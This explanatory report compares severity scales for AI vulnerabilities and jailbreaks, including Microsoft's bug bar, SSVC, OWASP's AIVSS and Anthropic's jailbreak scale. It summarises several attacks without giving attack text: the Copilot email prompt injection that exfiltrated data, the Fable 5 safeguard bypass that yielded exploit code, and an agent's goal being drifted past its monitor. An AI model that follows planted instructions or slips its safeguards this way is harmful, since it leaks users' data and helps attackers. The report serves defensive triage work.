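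Some of the levels are also hard to reconcile with each other. Stealing a confidential model is Critical, but reconstructing customers' payment records from its training data is only Important. The online services bar would rate missing access controls Critical if they directly exposed another customer's sensitive data. The lower rating for reconstruction may be justified, since an attacker usually gets records from a model one at a time and can't be sure they are right. But the AI bar already excludes attacks that don't give the attacker enough confidence in the result (without saying how much is enough), so uncertainty seems to lower the rating twice.

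### Rating the Copilot flaw

The Copilot flaw CVE-2025-32711 takes only a few steps to rate:

- Type: the attacker plants instructions in an email, and Copilot follows them. This is prompt injection.
- Consequence: the attacker can steal another user's data. Field Effect, a security company, lists chat histories, documents and files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service.
- Clicks: none.
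- Level: Critical.

This matches the Critical label from Microsoft's CVSS score of 9.3. Microsoft alone was responsible for fixing the flaw because, according to the GCVE record, the product runs only as a hosted service.

The prompt injection row fits better than the row for extracting other users' inputs, because the attack reached documents as well as chat histories and depended on planted instructions. A rater could still argue for the second row, which goes no higher than Important, because chat histories include what other users typed. The AI bar has no written rule for choosing between two rows that both fit, though the Windows bar has a partial one. If an attacker can achieve something worse by combining a flaw with a feature that works as designed, the rater uses the worse category.

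The dispute between Microsoft and NIST over Scope and Integrity doesn't affect the bug bar's rating, because the prompt injection row uses neither. NIST judged that the attack needed no action from the victim and exposed confidential data, which is enough to make the flaw Critical.

The two methods disagree on a second Copilot flaw, CVE-2025-53787. Microsoft rated it Critical but gave it a CVSS score of 7.5, which is only High, according to STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025), a security firm's copy of Microsoft's data. Its vector has the same eight base choices that NIST made for the first flaw. The Critical label fits the bug bar, which gives that rating to stealing another user's data without a click, even if the attacker can't change anything. A customer who sorted by label would treat the two flaws alike, even though Microsoft's scores for them differ by 1.8 points.

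Microsoft uses the AI bar as a guideline and says it also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, which the bar's rows don't cover. Microsoft doesn't explain how much this can change the severity level. That matters for language models, which may follow a planted instruction on one occasion and ignore it on the next. The bar doesn't specify whether an attack that works once in fifty attempts should still be rated Critical.

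### Harmful content has no level

Microsoft classifies reports of harmful content only as in scope or out of scope for investigation "at this stage". The content ranges from offensive language to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To decide whether a report is in scope, the company considers how detailed the model's response is, whether the information is available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the model.

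A report that a chatbot swore can therefore receive the same classification as a report that one gave new, usable instructions for making a nerve agent. Microsoft's staff presumably have some way to prioritize the nerve agent report, but the published bar doesn't provide it.

Leaving out the levels is still defensible. The severity of a dangerous answer depends on who reads it, what they already know and what they do next, whereas that of a data leak depends largely on what the attacker gets and how. Microsoft calls this an emerging area and asks researchers for reports that could help it develop its standards. A yes-or-no decision is less likely to mislead people than four levels that nobody knows how to tell apart, but it doesn't help anyone decide which of two in-scope cases to handle first.

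### Google pays by category

Google's AI bug bounty, launched in October 2025, also uses a categorical table, but this one sets a payment for each category. SecurityWeek, a trade news site, reports that Google pays up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product, and up to $15,000 for a similar attack in a standard one. Stealing sensitive data earns up to $15,000 in flagship and standard products and up to $10,000 in others. According to Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*, bonuses for exceptional reports can raise the top reward to $30,000. Model theft and flaws that help with phishing earn up to $5,000, according to the same article.

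In flagship products, Google pays more for bugs that let an attacker change a victim's data than for bugs that let an attacker steal it, whereas Microsoft's prompt injection row groups stealing data with acting on the victim's behalf. Google also puts model theft near the bottom of its scale, while Microsoft rates it Critical if the model is confidential.

These payments are only a rough guide to how severe Google considers a flaw. A company may pay little for a serious flaw because it expects few useful reports, or because its own staff already look for flaws of that kind. Novelty also affects the rewards, according to Expert Insights. But Google probably worries less about model theft than Microsoft does, since the fourfold difference between its rewards for account changes and model theft would be hard to explain otherwise.

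Google also decides which reports are in scope. Its earlier criteria for AI reports excluded harmful uses that were already possible with other tools, such as getting an answer that was available online (Google, 2023). Microsoft similarly considers whether the information in harmful content is available elsewhere.

### SSVC: from categories to an action

With Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, or SSVC, the rater answers categorical questions and arrives at an action instead of a severity. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute created it with CISA in 2019 for ordinary software, and the two developed a version for government and critical infrastructure the following year. CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* gives four possible outcomes:

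- Track: no action is necessary now, and the organisation can fix the flaw on its usual schedule.
- Track*: the usual schedule still applies, but someone should watch more closely for changes.
- Attend: supervisors need to get involved, and the fix should come sooner than usual.
- Act: senior leaders need to get involved as well, and the fix should come as soon as possible.

CISA's guide to the method (2022) sets out five questions. The rater decides whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and whether a successful attack gives them partial or total control of the affected system (total disclosure of its information counts as total control). The rater also judges how much essential work depends on the product and how badly a compromise could harm the public, then combines these two answers into one impact value. The impact is High if an essential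 function depends directly on the product or the harm could be irreversible, Low if both answers are minimal, and Medium otherwise.

The whole decision tree fits in a table:

| Exploitation so far | Automatable? | Control gained | Low impact | Medium impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None known | No | Partial | Track | Track | Track |
| None known | No | Total | Track | Track | Track* |
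| None known | Yes | Partial or total | Track | Track | Attend |
| Method is public | No | Partial | Track | Track | Track* |
| Method is public | No | Total | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Method is public | Yes | Partial | Track | Track | Attend |
| Method is public | Yes | Total | Track | Track* | Attend |
| Attacks under way | No | Partial | Track | Track | Attend |
| Attacks under way | No | Total | Track | Attend | Act |
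| Attacks under way | Yes | Partial | Attend | Attend | Act |
| Attacks under way | Yes | Total | Attend | Act | Act |

No flaw reaches Act unless attackers are already using it. The Copilot flaw had a severity of 9.3 out of 10, but it might require no immediate action because there was no known exploitation. An attacker could probably have automated the attack by sending the same email to many people. Whether the attacker gained partial or total control is debatable, but it doesn't change the result here. If Copilot only supports an organisation's essential functions, and the harm isn't irreversible, the result is Track. If an essential function depends directly on Copilot, the result is Attend.

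In June 2026 the US government made a simpler tree of this kind compulsory for its civilian agencies through Binding Operational Directive 26-04 (CISA, 2026). *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the directive as a move away from CVSS scores. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out the tree as four questions with two answers each: whether the flaw is on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, whether strangers can reach the affected system over a public network, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether they would gain partial or total control. The sixteen combinations of answers lead to deadlines ranging from three days (in some cases with a search for signs of a break-in) to the next major upgrade.

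Suppose an agency runs software that is exposed to the internet and has a flaw like the one in Copilot. Nobody has exploited the flaw, but attackers could automate an attack. The agency has 14 days to fix it if the attack would give attackers partial control, and three days if it would give them total control. Under the 2022 tree, the same flaw might be rated only Track. The new tree gives more weight to exposure, and in its notice CISA argues for speed because AI may leave defenders less time between the release of a fix and the first attack.

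According to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*, CISA tested the directive's timelines at one large agency and found that 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day window, while 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. CISA wrote the rule and chose the agency, and the test covered ordinary software, so the results for AI flaws could be quite different. Still, the test shows that a few categories can separate urgent work from the rest. The same article names Jonathan Spring, who had criticised the CVSS formula while at Carnegie Mellon, as a senior technical adviser at CISA and co-author of its case for the directive.

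### Weaknesses and replies

A bug bar can only rate flaws that its writers thought of. AI systems keep producing new ones, and even data poisoning, which Microsoft has known about since at least 2019, now has no row in the AI bar. A rater could fall back on the older bars. Microsoft said in 2023 that tampering directly with a model's stored weights was ordinary Tampering, and poisoned training data could be treated the same way. Under the general bar, a lasting change to data is Important in a common set-up and Moderate in an unusual one. But this rating doesn't account for what the poisoned model does, so a spam filter and a medical system could receive the same level.

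When a bug bar has no row for a failure, the rater can see that the scheme may not fit. The CVSS formula, however, produces a score for any set of choices, including ones that miss the main harm. It has metrics for secrecy, tampering and loss of access, but none for a chatbot that encourages someone to harm themselves. A rater could score that failure in CVSS, get a low number or even zero, and might treat the result as a real measure of its severity.

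Coarse levels can also group together flaws with very different consequences. Microsoft's row for zero-click prompt injection covers both the theft of one email and the theft of a company's entire archive. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson et al., 2025) compared four rating systems, including SSVC and CVSS, on 600 vulnerabilities from Microsoft's monthly security updates. So many flaws fell into so few groups that analysts would struggle to decide which to fix first. The vulnerabilities were in Microsoft products in general, so the size of the problem for AI flaws is unknown.

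The usual defence of broad severity levels is that a level only needs to determine what the organisation will do. If every Critical flaw is assigned to an engineer the same day, ranking those flaws from 9.0 to 10.0 adds little. When there aren't enough engineers, the team needs a second fact to sort by, such as how many customers each flaw exposes, and it is better to record that fact separately than to include it in a decimal score. CVSS also produces ties, with thousands of ordinary vulnerabilities sharing a score of 9.8.

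Sharp boundaries are harder to defend. In the general bar, a set-up counts as common if it is on by default or reaches more than 10% of users. A flaw in an optional feature that lets an attacker permanently alter data can move from Moderate to Important as the feature grows from 9% of users to 11%, even though each victim suffers the same harm. A feature that reaches exactly 10% fits neither the definition of a common set-up nor that of a less common one. Microsoft's bars also differ in how they treat clicks. Under the Windows bar, following a link in an email is too ordinary to lower the severity, but under the AI bar, a data theft that needs a single click drops from Critical to Important.

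These boundaries depend on facts, unlike the line between a 6 and a 7 in DREAD. Someone who wants to lower the rating of a zero-click flaw has to claim that the victim must click, which a tester can check in an afternoon. Microsoft accepts some crudeness to keep the boundaries factual. Under the Windows bar, it matters whether a warning appears, but not how clear it is or how likely users are to click past it. This is a poor way to estimate danger, but it probably helps two engineers agree on a rating. That would need to be measured, as would agreement among SSVC raters.

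Some discretion remains however carefully the rows are written. Microsoft reserves the right to classify anything its AI bar doesn't cover, and its staff make the decision even when the company will owe a reward. Publishing the bar gives outsiders some protection, because a researcher who disagrees can quote the row they think should apply. Microsoft said in 2023 that it wanted researchers and its own engineers to have a common framework for discussing a flaw's impact. Google has a more concrete safeguard, in which a single panel reviews every report and pays the higher reward when a flaw fits both its security table and its abuse table.

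CISA answers some of the questions centrally. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* reports that CISA will supply agencies with data on vulnerabilities and review the deadlines every year, which should also keep the table current. Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* cautions that information on whether attackers can automate an attack, or how much control they would gain, may be incomplete or hard to verify. The guidance also doesn't cover flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them, or flaws that have no fix yet.

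CISA's 2022 SSVC guide deliberately leaves out an "unknown" option, so analysts can't record doubt in their answers. They are instead supposed to choose the most reasonable assumption based on past events, which by the guide's own account requires reliable historical evidence. Analysts have decades of attacks on ordinary software to draw on, but at most a few years of attacks on assistants that read strangers' emails and act on them.

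## How do the new scales for AI agents and jailbreaks work?

In 2026, two organisations published scales specifically for rating AI failures. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, wrote one for AI agents, systems that plan a task and carry it out with tools such as email or a database. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, drafted the other for jailbreaks, which Microsoft's AI bug bar mostly leaves out. Both scales give points for several factors and combine them, much as DREAD does. Their published examples all concern AI, but most are hypothetical, so they illustrate the arithmetic without testing how well the ratings match real harm.

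### AIVSS: ten agent factors on top of CVSS

OWASP's scale is the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026) announced version 0.8 on 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. That version was still current in July, according to *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a Resilient Cyber newsletter article by one of the project's founding members.

OWASP assumes that the same flaw does more damage inside an agent than inside ordinary software. Its example is SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. The flaw might score 8.0 in a tool that only produces reports, but OWASP thinks it should be rated Critical in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

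The rater starts with a CVSS 4.0 score. OWASP doesn't accept scores from version 3.1, so a rater can't use either of the scores that Microsoft and NIST gave the Copilot flaw. The rater then gives 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors:

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | Acts alone only in test or non-critical settings | Acts alone in live or critical systems |
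| Tools | None, or read-only | Can make changes, within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools, such as cloud or industrial controls |
| Natural language | Structured inputs only | Language serves for searches and questions, not actions | Prompts directly drive planning and tool use |
| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals, such as a user's location | Broad signals drive its decisions |
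| Non-determinism | The same input gives the same result | Results vary within strict guardrails | Results vary widely, with weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Full logs | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory lasts for one session | Memory lasts across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | Limited switching between roles | Can take on other roles or cross between customers |
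| Multi-agent | Works alone | Works with one or two known agents | Works in a complex network of agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed set-up | Can change its own prompts or settings | Can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code |

Two equations turn these answers into a score:

- Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of the ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier.
- AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor, rounded to one decimal place.

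The uplift, which OWASP calls the Agentic AI Risk Score, raises the CVSS score part of the way to 10. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working exploit or a detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 if safeguards are absent or ineffective, 0.83 if they are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong (validated and consistently enforceable).

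The defaults are 0.97 and 1.00, so a rater with no information about exploits or safeguards assumes that an exploit exists and that no safeguard works. OWASP argues that it takes very little to turn a demonstration into a real attack on an agent. Many attacks on agents are written in plain language, and attackers can use AI to turn a written description into a working exploit.

AIVSS uses the same severity bands as CVSS, with High starting at 7.0 and Critical at 9.0. The shared bands make it easy to put scores from both systems in one list, but OWASP warns against this because the scores are not directly comparable.

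### A worked example

In one of OWASP's ten examples, an attacker gradually shifts an online assistant's goal over a long conversation. The assistant gives inaccurate results, and the monitoring system doesn't notice. The CVSS score is only 2.1 (Low), because the attack is difficult and the damage is slight.

OWASP gives the assistant 1 each for natural language, context, non-determinism, opacity, persistence and self-modification. It gives 0.5 for autonomy, because the attacker has to keep the conversation going, and 0 each for tools, identity and multi-agent interaction. The total is 6.5.

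| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 10 − 2.1 | 7.9 |
| Uplift | 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 | 4.98 |
| CVSS plus uplift | 2.1 + 4.98 | 7.08 |
| AIVSS score | 7.08 × 1.00, rounded | 7.1 (High) |

The result depends heavily on the defaults. The score would fall to 4.7 if either nobody had a working exploit, which carries a multiplier of 0.50, or the safeguards were strong. Lowering any one factor by half a point would make it 6.7. All three results are Medium.

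The mitigation factor multiplies the whole score, so no flaw can score above 8.3 with partial mitigation or above 6.7 with strong mitigation. A flaw can therefore be Critical only if its safeguards are absent or ineffective. Partial mitigation includes safeguards that nobody has tested under realistic conditions, so a team could avoid a Critical label by pointing to an untested filter.

Strong mitigation can lower the AIVSS score below the CVSS score, even though OWASP calls the CVSS score the "baseline risk floor". In another OWASP example, an attacker turns an agent's code generation tools against a company's internal systems. The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.4 and an AIVSS score of 9.9, which strong mitigation would reduce to 6.6. OWASP chose the 0.67 multiplier for strong mitigation by consensus and calls it provisional until organisations report how well their safeguards work.

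### Do the factors measure severity?

Some of the factors clearly affect how much harm a flaw can do. In OWASP's example of a water treatment agent, malware feeds the agent false data and the agent shuts off a city's water supply. CVSS rates this 6.9, or Medium, while AIVSS rates it 9.2, or Critical, which is surely the better label. But the increase comes from how the agent is built rather than from what the city loses. A similar agent that ran an ornamental fountain would also get 9.2 if the rater chose the same CVSS levels.

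The use of natural language is a weaker reason to raise a severity score. Almost every assistant based on a language model takes instructions in ordinary language, so this factor mostly describes the product rather than the vulnerability. It may make an attack easier, because the attacker doesn't have to write code, but it doesn't make the consequences worse. Non-determinism, another factor, could help the defender by making an attack less reliable. AIVSS nonetheless weights every factor equally, so a full point for natural language raises the score as much as a full point for control over a city's pumps.

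The method also counts some connections twice. OWASP tells raters to include in the CVSS score any harm to systems that the agent can reach through its tools or through other agents. The tools and multi-agent factors then add points for the same connections. In the code generation example, the agent's link to internal development systems raises the CVSS impact and also gets the maximum score on both factors.

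It's also unclear whether a rater should score the agent or the flaw. The rubric describes the agent, which would give every flaw in one agent the same factor sum. With no mitigation, the two equations then reduce to

AIVSS score = 10*k* + (1 − *k*) × CVSS score,

where *k* is the factor sum divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier. If *k* is the same for every flaw, the flaws stay in the order that CVSS gave them, apart from ties caused by rounding. The ten factors would help to compare one agent with another, but they would not help anyone decide which flaw in a single agent to fix first.

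In its examples, OWASP scores each factor by how much it matters to the particular flaw. Natural language gets 0 for a tampered software library because the attack is entirely in code. Scoring this way allows the order of the flaws to change, but some scores don't fit the rubric's definitions. The rubric defines persistence as the agent's memory, yet the library example gets 0.5 for it because the attacker's code stays until someone replaces the library. Opacity is supposed to be about logs, but a deepfake example gets 1 because the victim can't detect the deception.

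In the combined equation, the original flaw can also have little effect on the score. For the online assistant, *k* is 0.63, so the score is 6.3 plus 37% of the CVSS score. Any flaw in that assistant with a CVSS score of 1.8 or more would be rated High or Critical. A flaw with a CVSS score of 0, which means it does no harm, would still get 6.3 if someone put it through the equation.

OWASP more or less accepts this, warning that patching a flaw without restricting the agent "will not materially reduce AIVSS risk". In ordinary vulnerability scoring, a patched flaw is no longer a problem. For a case like the online assistant, OWASP reasonably advises limiting its memory or autonomy, because the next manipulation may use a different flaw. But the 7.1 then mainly rates the assistant's design, and an engineer would learn more about what to change from the ten separate answers.

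### OWASP's warning about its own scores

OWASP cautions that AIVSS scores are ordinal, so a step from 5.0 to 6.0 may not represent the same increase in severity as a step from 9.0 to 10.0. It therefore advises users not to average scores across findings and to treat scores in the same band as equal, so 9.4 and 9.7 have the same priority. Scores in different bands, such as 6.8 and 7.2, still differ in priority.

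This is unusually frank for the publisher of a scoring system, although OWASP's explanation of "ordinal" is muddled. It says the scores are ordinal because the uplift can change the order that CVSS gave, but whether a scale is ordinal doesn't depend on whether another scale gives the same order.

The bigger problem is that the formula contradicts the warning. It averages ten ordinal factor ratings by dividing their sum by 10, and it subtracts the CVSS score from 10 as if that score were a measured distance.

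Ranking by severity band would also leave little to choose between OWASP's own ten examples:

| | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By CVSS score | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| By AIVSS score | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 |

Real findings would probably be more spread out, because OWASP assumed in every example that an exploit existed and that no safeguard worked. Still, a team with these ten findings would have seven of equal priority. A small scoring change can also alter a finding's priority. An example in which an insider corrupts an agent's memory scores 8.9, and half a point more on any factor that isn't already at its maximum would raise it to 9.1, which OWASP's rule gives the same priority as 10.0.

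OWASP is working on a companion method, based on SSVC, that would turn the bands into decisions about how to respond. Because so much of the AIVSS score depends on the agent's design, a decision tree that branched directly on autonomy and tools might produce those decisions without the score.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic's jailbreak scale came out of a dispute with the US government. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and was meant for general use. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

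On 12 June, after learning of Amazon's report, the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic says the bypass was minor because, in its own tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and every model could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also called the jailbreak "minor" at most, though Techzine admitted it knew very little about the details.

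The two sides had no shared way to describe how serious the bypass was. Anthropic argues that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for deciding when to step in. With a common scale, both sides could have seen whether they disagreed about what the model had done or about how much it mattered. The scale might still not have prevented the suspension, since officials could have scored the bypass higher than Anthropic did.

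### Four axes and five levels

Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, or CJS, in July 2026. It covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and it has four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | The output matches an expert's work, or speeds experts up greatly |
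| Breadth | How many kinds of target, task or attack it works for | It works on a single vulnerability | It works across many tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or might as well be |

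The rater adds the four scores, and the sum determines a provisional level: CJS-0 (Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) or CJS-4 (Critical). According to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026), a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a harmless SQL injection example like those in common tutorials is CJS-0.

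The first axis concerns expertise in hacking and the third concerns expertise in using language models, so a technique can score high on one and low on the other. For example, a technique might work only for a skilled prompter but produce output that would impress a professional hacker. Anthropic also lowers the score for capability gain if many of the outputs are wrong and an expert has to pick out the good ones.

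If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, even if it is public and a beginner can use it for everything. This is because Anthropic is trying to measure what a jailbreak lets attackers do that they otherwise couldn't. Microsoft and Google consider the same thing when they ask whether a harmful answer is available elsewhere, but they do so to decide whether a report is in scope.

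On Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 dispute, Amazon's technique would presumably have scored zero for capability gain and been rated CJS-0. An official who wasn't persuaded by Anthropic's tests would have had to give it at least 1. The technique would then have received points on the other three axes too, and its level could have jumped. Because one point for capability gain can change the level so much, arguments about a rating will probably focus on that axis.

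The provisional level is also a floor. Someone may raise it if the scores seem to understate the danger, but nobody may lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- The jailbreak produced something dangerous in itself, such as a new and hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely used software.
- Anthropic has no way to fix the problem soon.
- The jailbreak becomes materially worse in combination with other known problems.

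The floor makes it harder for a company to argue for a lower rating after seeing a bad result. It doesn't stop anyone from lowering an axis score before adding up the scores, which is the kind of bargaining Shostack described with DREAD. Ratings will also tend to drift upwards, because the rule allows mistaken increases but not mistaken decreases. Erring upwards is probably better for a scale meant to catch dangerous capabilities, although the harm from overreacting was clear in June.

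The first reason on the list matters most for the total score. A jailbreak that works only once, on one target, gets 0 for breadth and perhaps little for ease of weaponization, but that one success could expose millions of computers. Anthropic needs human judgement here because the total would be too low.

### Can a sum be exponential?

Anthropic intends the levels to be exponential, with each one several times more serious than the last. Adding points can produce such a scale if every point multiplies seriousness by the same amount *b*, because a jailbreak with *n* more points than another is then *b*ⁿ times as serious.

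To illustrate the claim with invented figures, suppose each level covers three points and is five times as serious as the one below. Each point would then multiply seriousness by the cube root of 5, or about 1.7.

First, a point has to be worth the same on every axis. Consider two hypothetical jailbreaks:

| | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
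| Secret, expert-level technique | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Public technique with a small benefit | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

Both jailbreaks get the same provisional level, wherever the boundaries between levels lie. This is right only if the public technique's three extra points for ease and discoverability exactly offset its three fewer points for capability gain, which may be true but would need to be shown. Anthropic's discretion rule would let a rater raise the first jailbreak's level, but it would be better if the scores already distinguished the two.

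Second, the levels have to cover equal numbers of points. If each point multiplies seriousness by 1.7, a level two points wide spans about a threefold increase in seriousness, and a level four points wide spans more than an eightfold increase.

The stop at zero also doesn't fit the exponential pattern. On an exponential scale, a score of 0 multiplies seriousness by *b*⁰, which is 1, and so leaves the other scores alone. Anthropic wants a capability gain of zero to cancel the other scores, so it has to add a separate rule, which makes the step from 0 to 1 far larger than any other on the axis.

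Even if these problems were fixed, there would be nothing to check the levels against. Earthquake magnitudes are also logarithmic, but seismologists can measure how far the ground moved, and there is no such unit for the seriousness of a jailbreak. Elsewhere in the draft, Anthropic describes the scale more modestly as "logarithmic in spirit", which seems fair. The logarithmic claim is a useful reminder that a CJS-4 is much worse than a CJS-3, but it doesn't establish that one CJS-4 is as bad as five CJS-3s.

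### Log4Shell: the same behaviour, a different level

Log4Shell is a vulnerability in Log4j, a free logging component that many Java programs use. It became public in December 2021. Anthropic uses Log4Shell as an example of how a jailbreak's level can fall without any change in the model.

In two of its three entries, someone jailbreaks an imaginary model in December 2021 and gets it to find Log4Shell. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw then, so the jailbreak has a high capability gain and is severe. In the third entry, someone jailbreaks a present-day model, which finds the same flaw and behaves in essentially the same way as the model in the other two. But Log4Shell is now famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

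This is a sensible way to set priorities. A company gains little by rushing to block something that any attacker can get from a free scanner, and doing so may hinder defenders. When Anthropic trained a new safety filter after Amazon's report, the filter also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

A CJS level needs a date because it describes how much a jailbreak added to what attackers could already do at the time, and another company's new product can lower it. The level also depends on what counts as an existing tool, and Anthropic includes other companies' AI models. Only the first company to release a model that gave away a particular dangerous capability would face a severe rating. Once several companies had released models that gave away the same capability, each could cite the others' models and rate its own jailbreak CJS-0, even though attackers would have more power than before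 the first release.

The low level also doesn't measure the damage an attacker could do. Log4Shell can still let someone take over an unpatched server. The "Informational" label applies to the jailbreak, not to the flaw it was used to find, so a customer who assumed from the label that the flaw was harmless would be badly mistaken.

### Discoverability returns

Discoverability makes up a quarter of Anthropic's scale. It is the DREAD factor that Shostack most wanted to remove, because it can change overnight, and CVSS 4.0 has no such metric.

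The old objection still applies, since posting a secret technique online could raise its level even if the model hasn't changed. Ease of weaponization may also overlap with discoverability, since more people are likely to find a technique by chance if it works on the first try.

Anthropic's rubric also raises a new objection, because the rating partly depends on who found the technique. A technique scores 0 if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Anthropic uses the scale to assess reports to its jailbreak bug bounty, according to *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), from the Spanish security blog El lado del mal. If rewards followed the levels, a researcher who reported a jailbreak privately would earn less than one whose technique was already public, which is the opposite of what a bounty should encourage. Giving a technique a 0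 also means assuming that nobody else has found it and kept quiet.

The case for rating discoverability is stronger for jailbreaks than for ordinary bugs. A jailbreak can be just a piece of text, so thousands of people may be able to use it as soon as it is published. A company that has just learned of one needs to know whether it has hours or weeks to respond. Discoverability is also easier to check under Anthropic's rubric than under DREAD, because a rater can often look up whether a technique is already public.

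These are good reasons to record discoverability, but not to add it to the other scores. Anthropic says that the first two axes describe what a jailbreak gives an attacker and the last two describe how quickly it could become a real problem. Only the first two measure severity in the strict sense. If Anthropic published the scores separately, a company could update the discoverability score on the day a technique leaked without changing the others.

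### Other scales and outside criticism

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since published version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kumari in *Explained*. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the framework has nearly the same four components as CJS, each scored from 0 to 3. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

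The Forum groups capability gain and scope under severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery under likelihood. CJS lacks this separation, although the Forum still adds the two parts into one final rating. Capability gain acts as a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. Depending on how the Forum applies the ceiling, it could prevent a public technique of little use from getting the same rating as a secret, expert-level one.

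The Forum gives its top score for capability gain to a jailbroken model that performs about as well as the same kind of model with no safeguards, so the score measures how completely the safeguards failed. Anthropic's top score requires expert-level output, which makes it a measure of how dangerous the result is. The Forum also stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and that the developer should deal with it through its usual policies and ordinary security ratings.

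0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* takes a rather different approach. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10:

JEF score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD).

BV is the share of AI companies whose models the jailbreak affects, BM is the share of models, and RT is the share of test subjects on which it works. FD covers how dangerous the outputs are. The first three are proportions that anyone can count, so we can meaningfully say that one jailbreak affects twice as many models as another, but the weights are still a matter of opinion.

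0DIN measures breadth partly by how many models a technique works on, while Anthropic measures it by how many tasks it works on. Suppose a jailbreak works on only one of 45 models, from one of five companies, but gets full marks for subjects and danger. Its JEF score is at most 6.5, but it could be rated CJS-4 if that model is far better at hacking than the rest. A jailbreak that works on every model but adds nothing to what existing tools can do could score well under JEF and be rated CJS-0.

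The newsletter Resilient Cyber objects that Anthropic's four axes leave out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is a nuisance in a customer service chatbot and a serious danger in an agent that can change a company's live systems. The newsletter predicts that most organisations won't adjust the rating for their own circumstances, since most never adjusted their CVSS scores.

The objection is fair for agents, but it matters less for the misuse that CJS covers. Someone who uses Fable 5 to write an attack needs only an ordinary account, and the damage happens on the victim's computers. When an outsider takes over a company's agent, the agent's tools and autonomy matter a great deal, and AIVSS records both among its factors. A company could usefully keep both sets of answers, as long as it didn't add them together.

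None of Anthropic's axes measures whether anyone is already using the jailbreak. This is surprising, because Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is actively using to devastate power grids or banks, and the company promises to start on preliminary safeguards immediately in such a case. The discretion to raise a level may cover active use, but raters could record it directly, as SSVC requires.

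Critics also worry about who owns the scale. Techzine describes Anthropic as trying to write the rules for the whole industry. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale run by the companies whose models it rates will struggle to gain trust, and suggests moving it to an independent body such as OWASP. Its author helped found AIVSS, so is hardly neutral. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are represented among AIVSS's founding members, but so are government agencies such as NIST and CISA, which gives outsiders more say than they have over a scale drafted by the labs.

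In its documentation for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak". If that term refers to CJS-4, Anthropic rated its own model on a scale it drafted itself. Outsiders could test the claim more easily if Anthropic published the four scores for each jailbreak it considered and the tools it used for comparison.

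## How is the severity of an AI incident graded?

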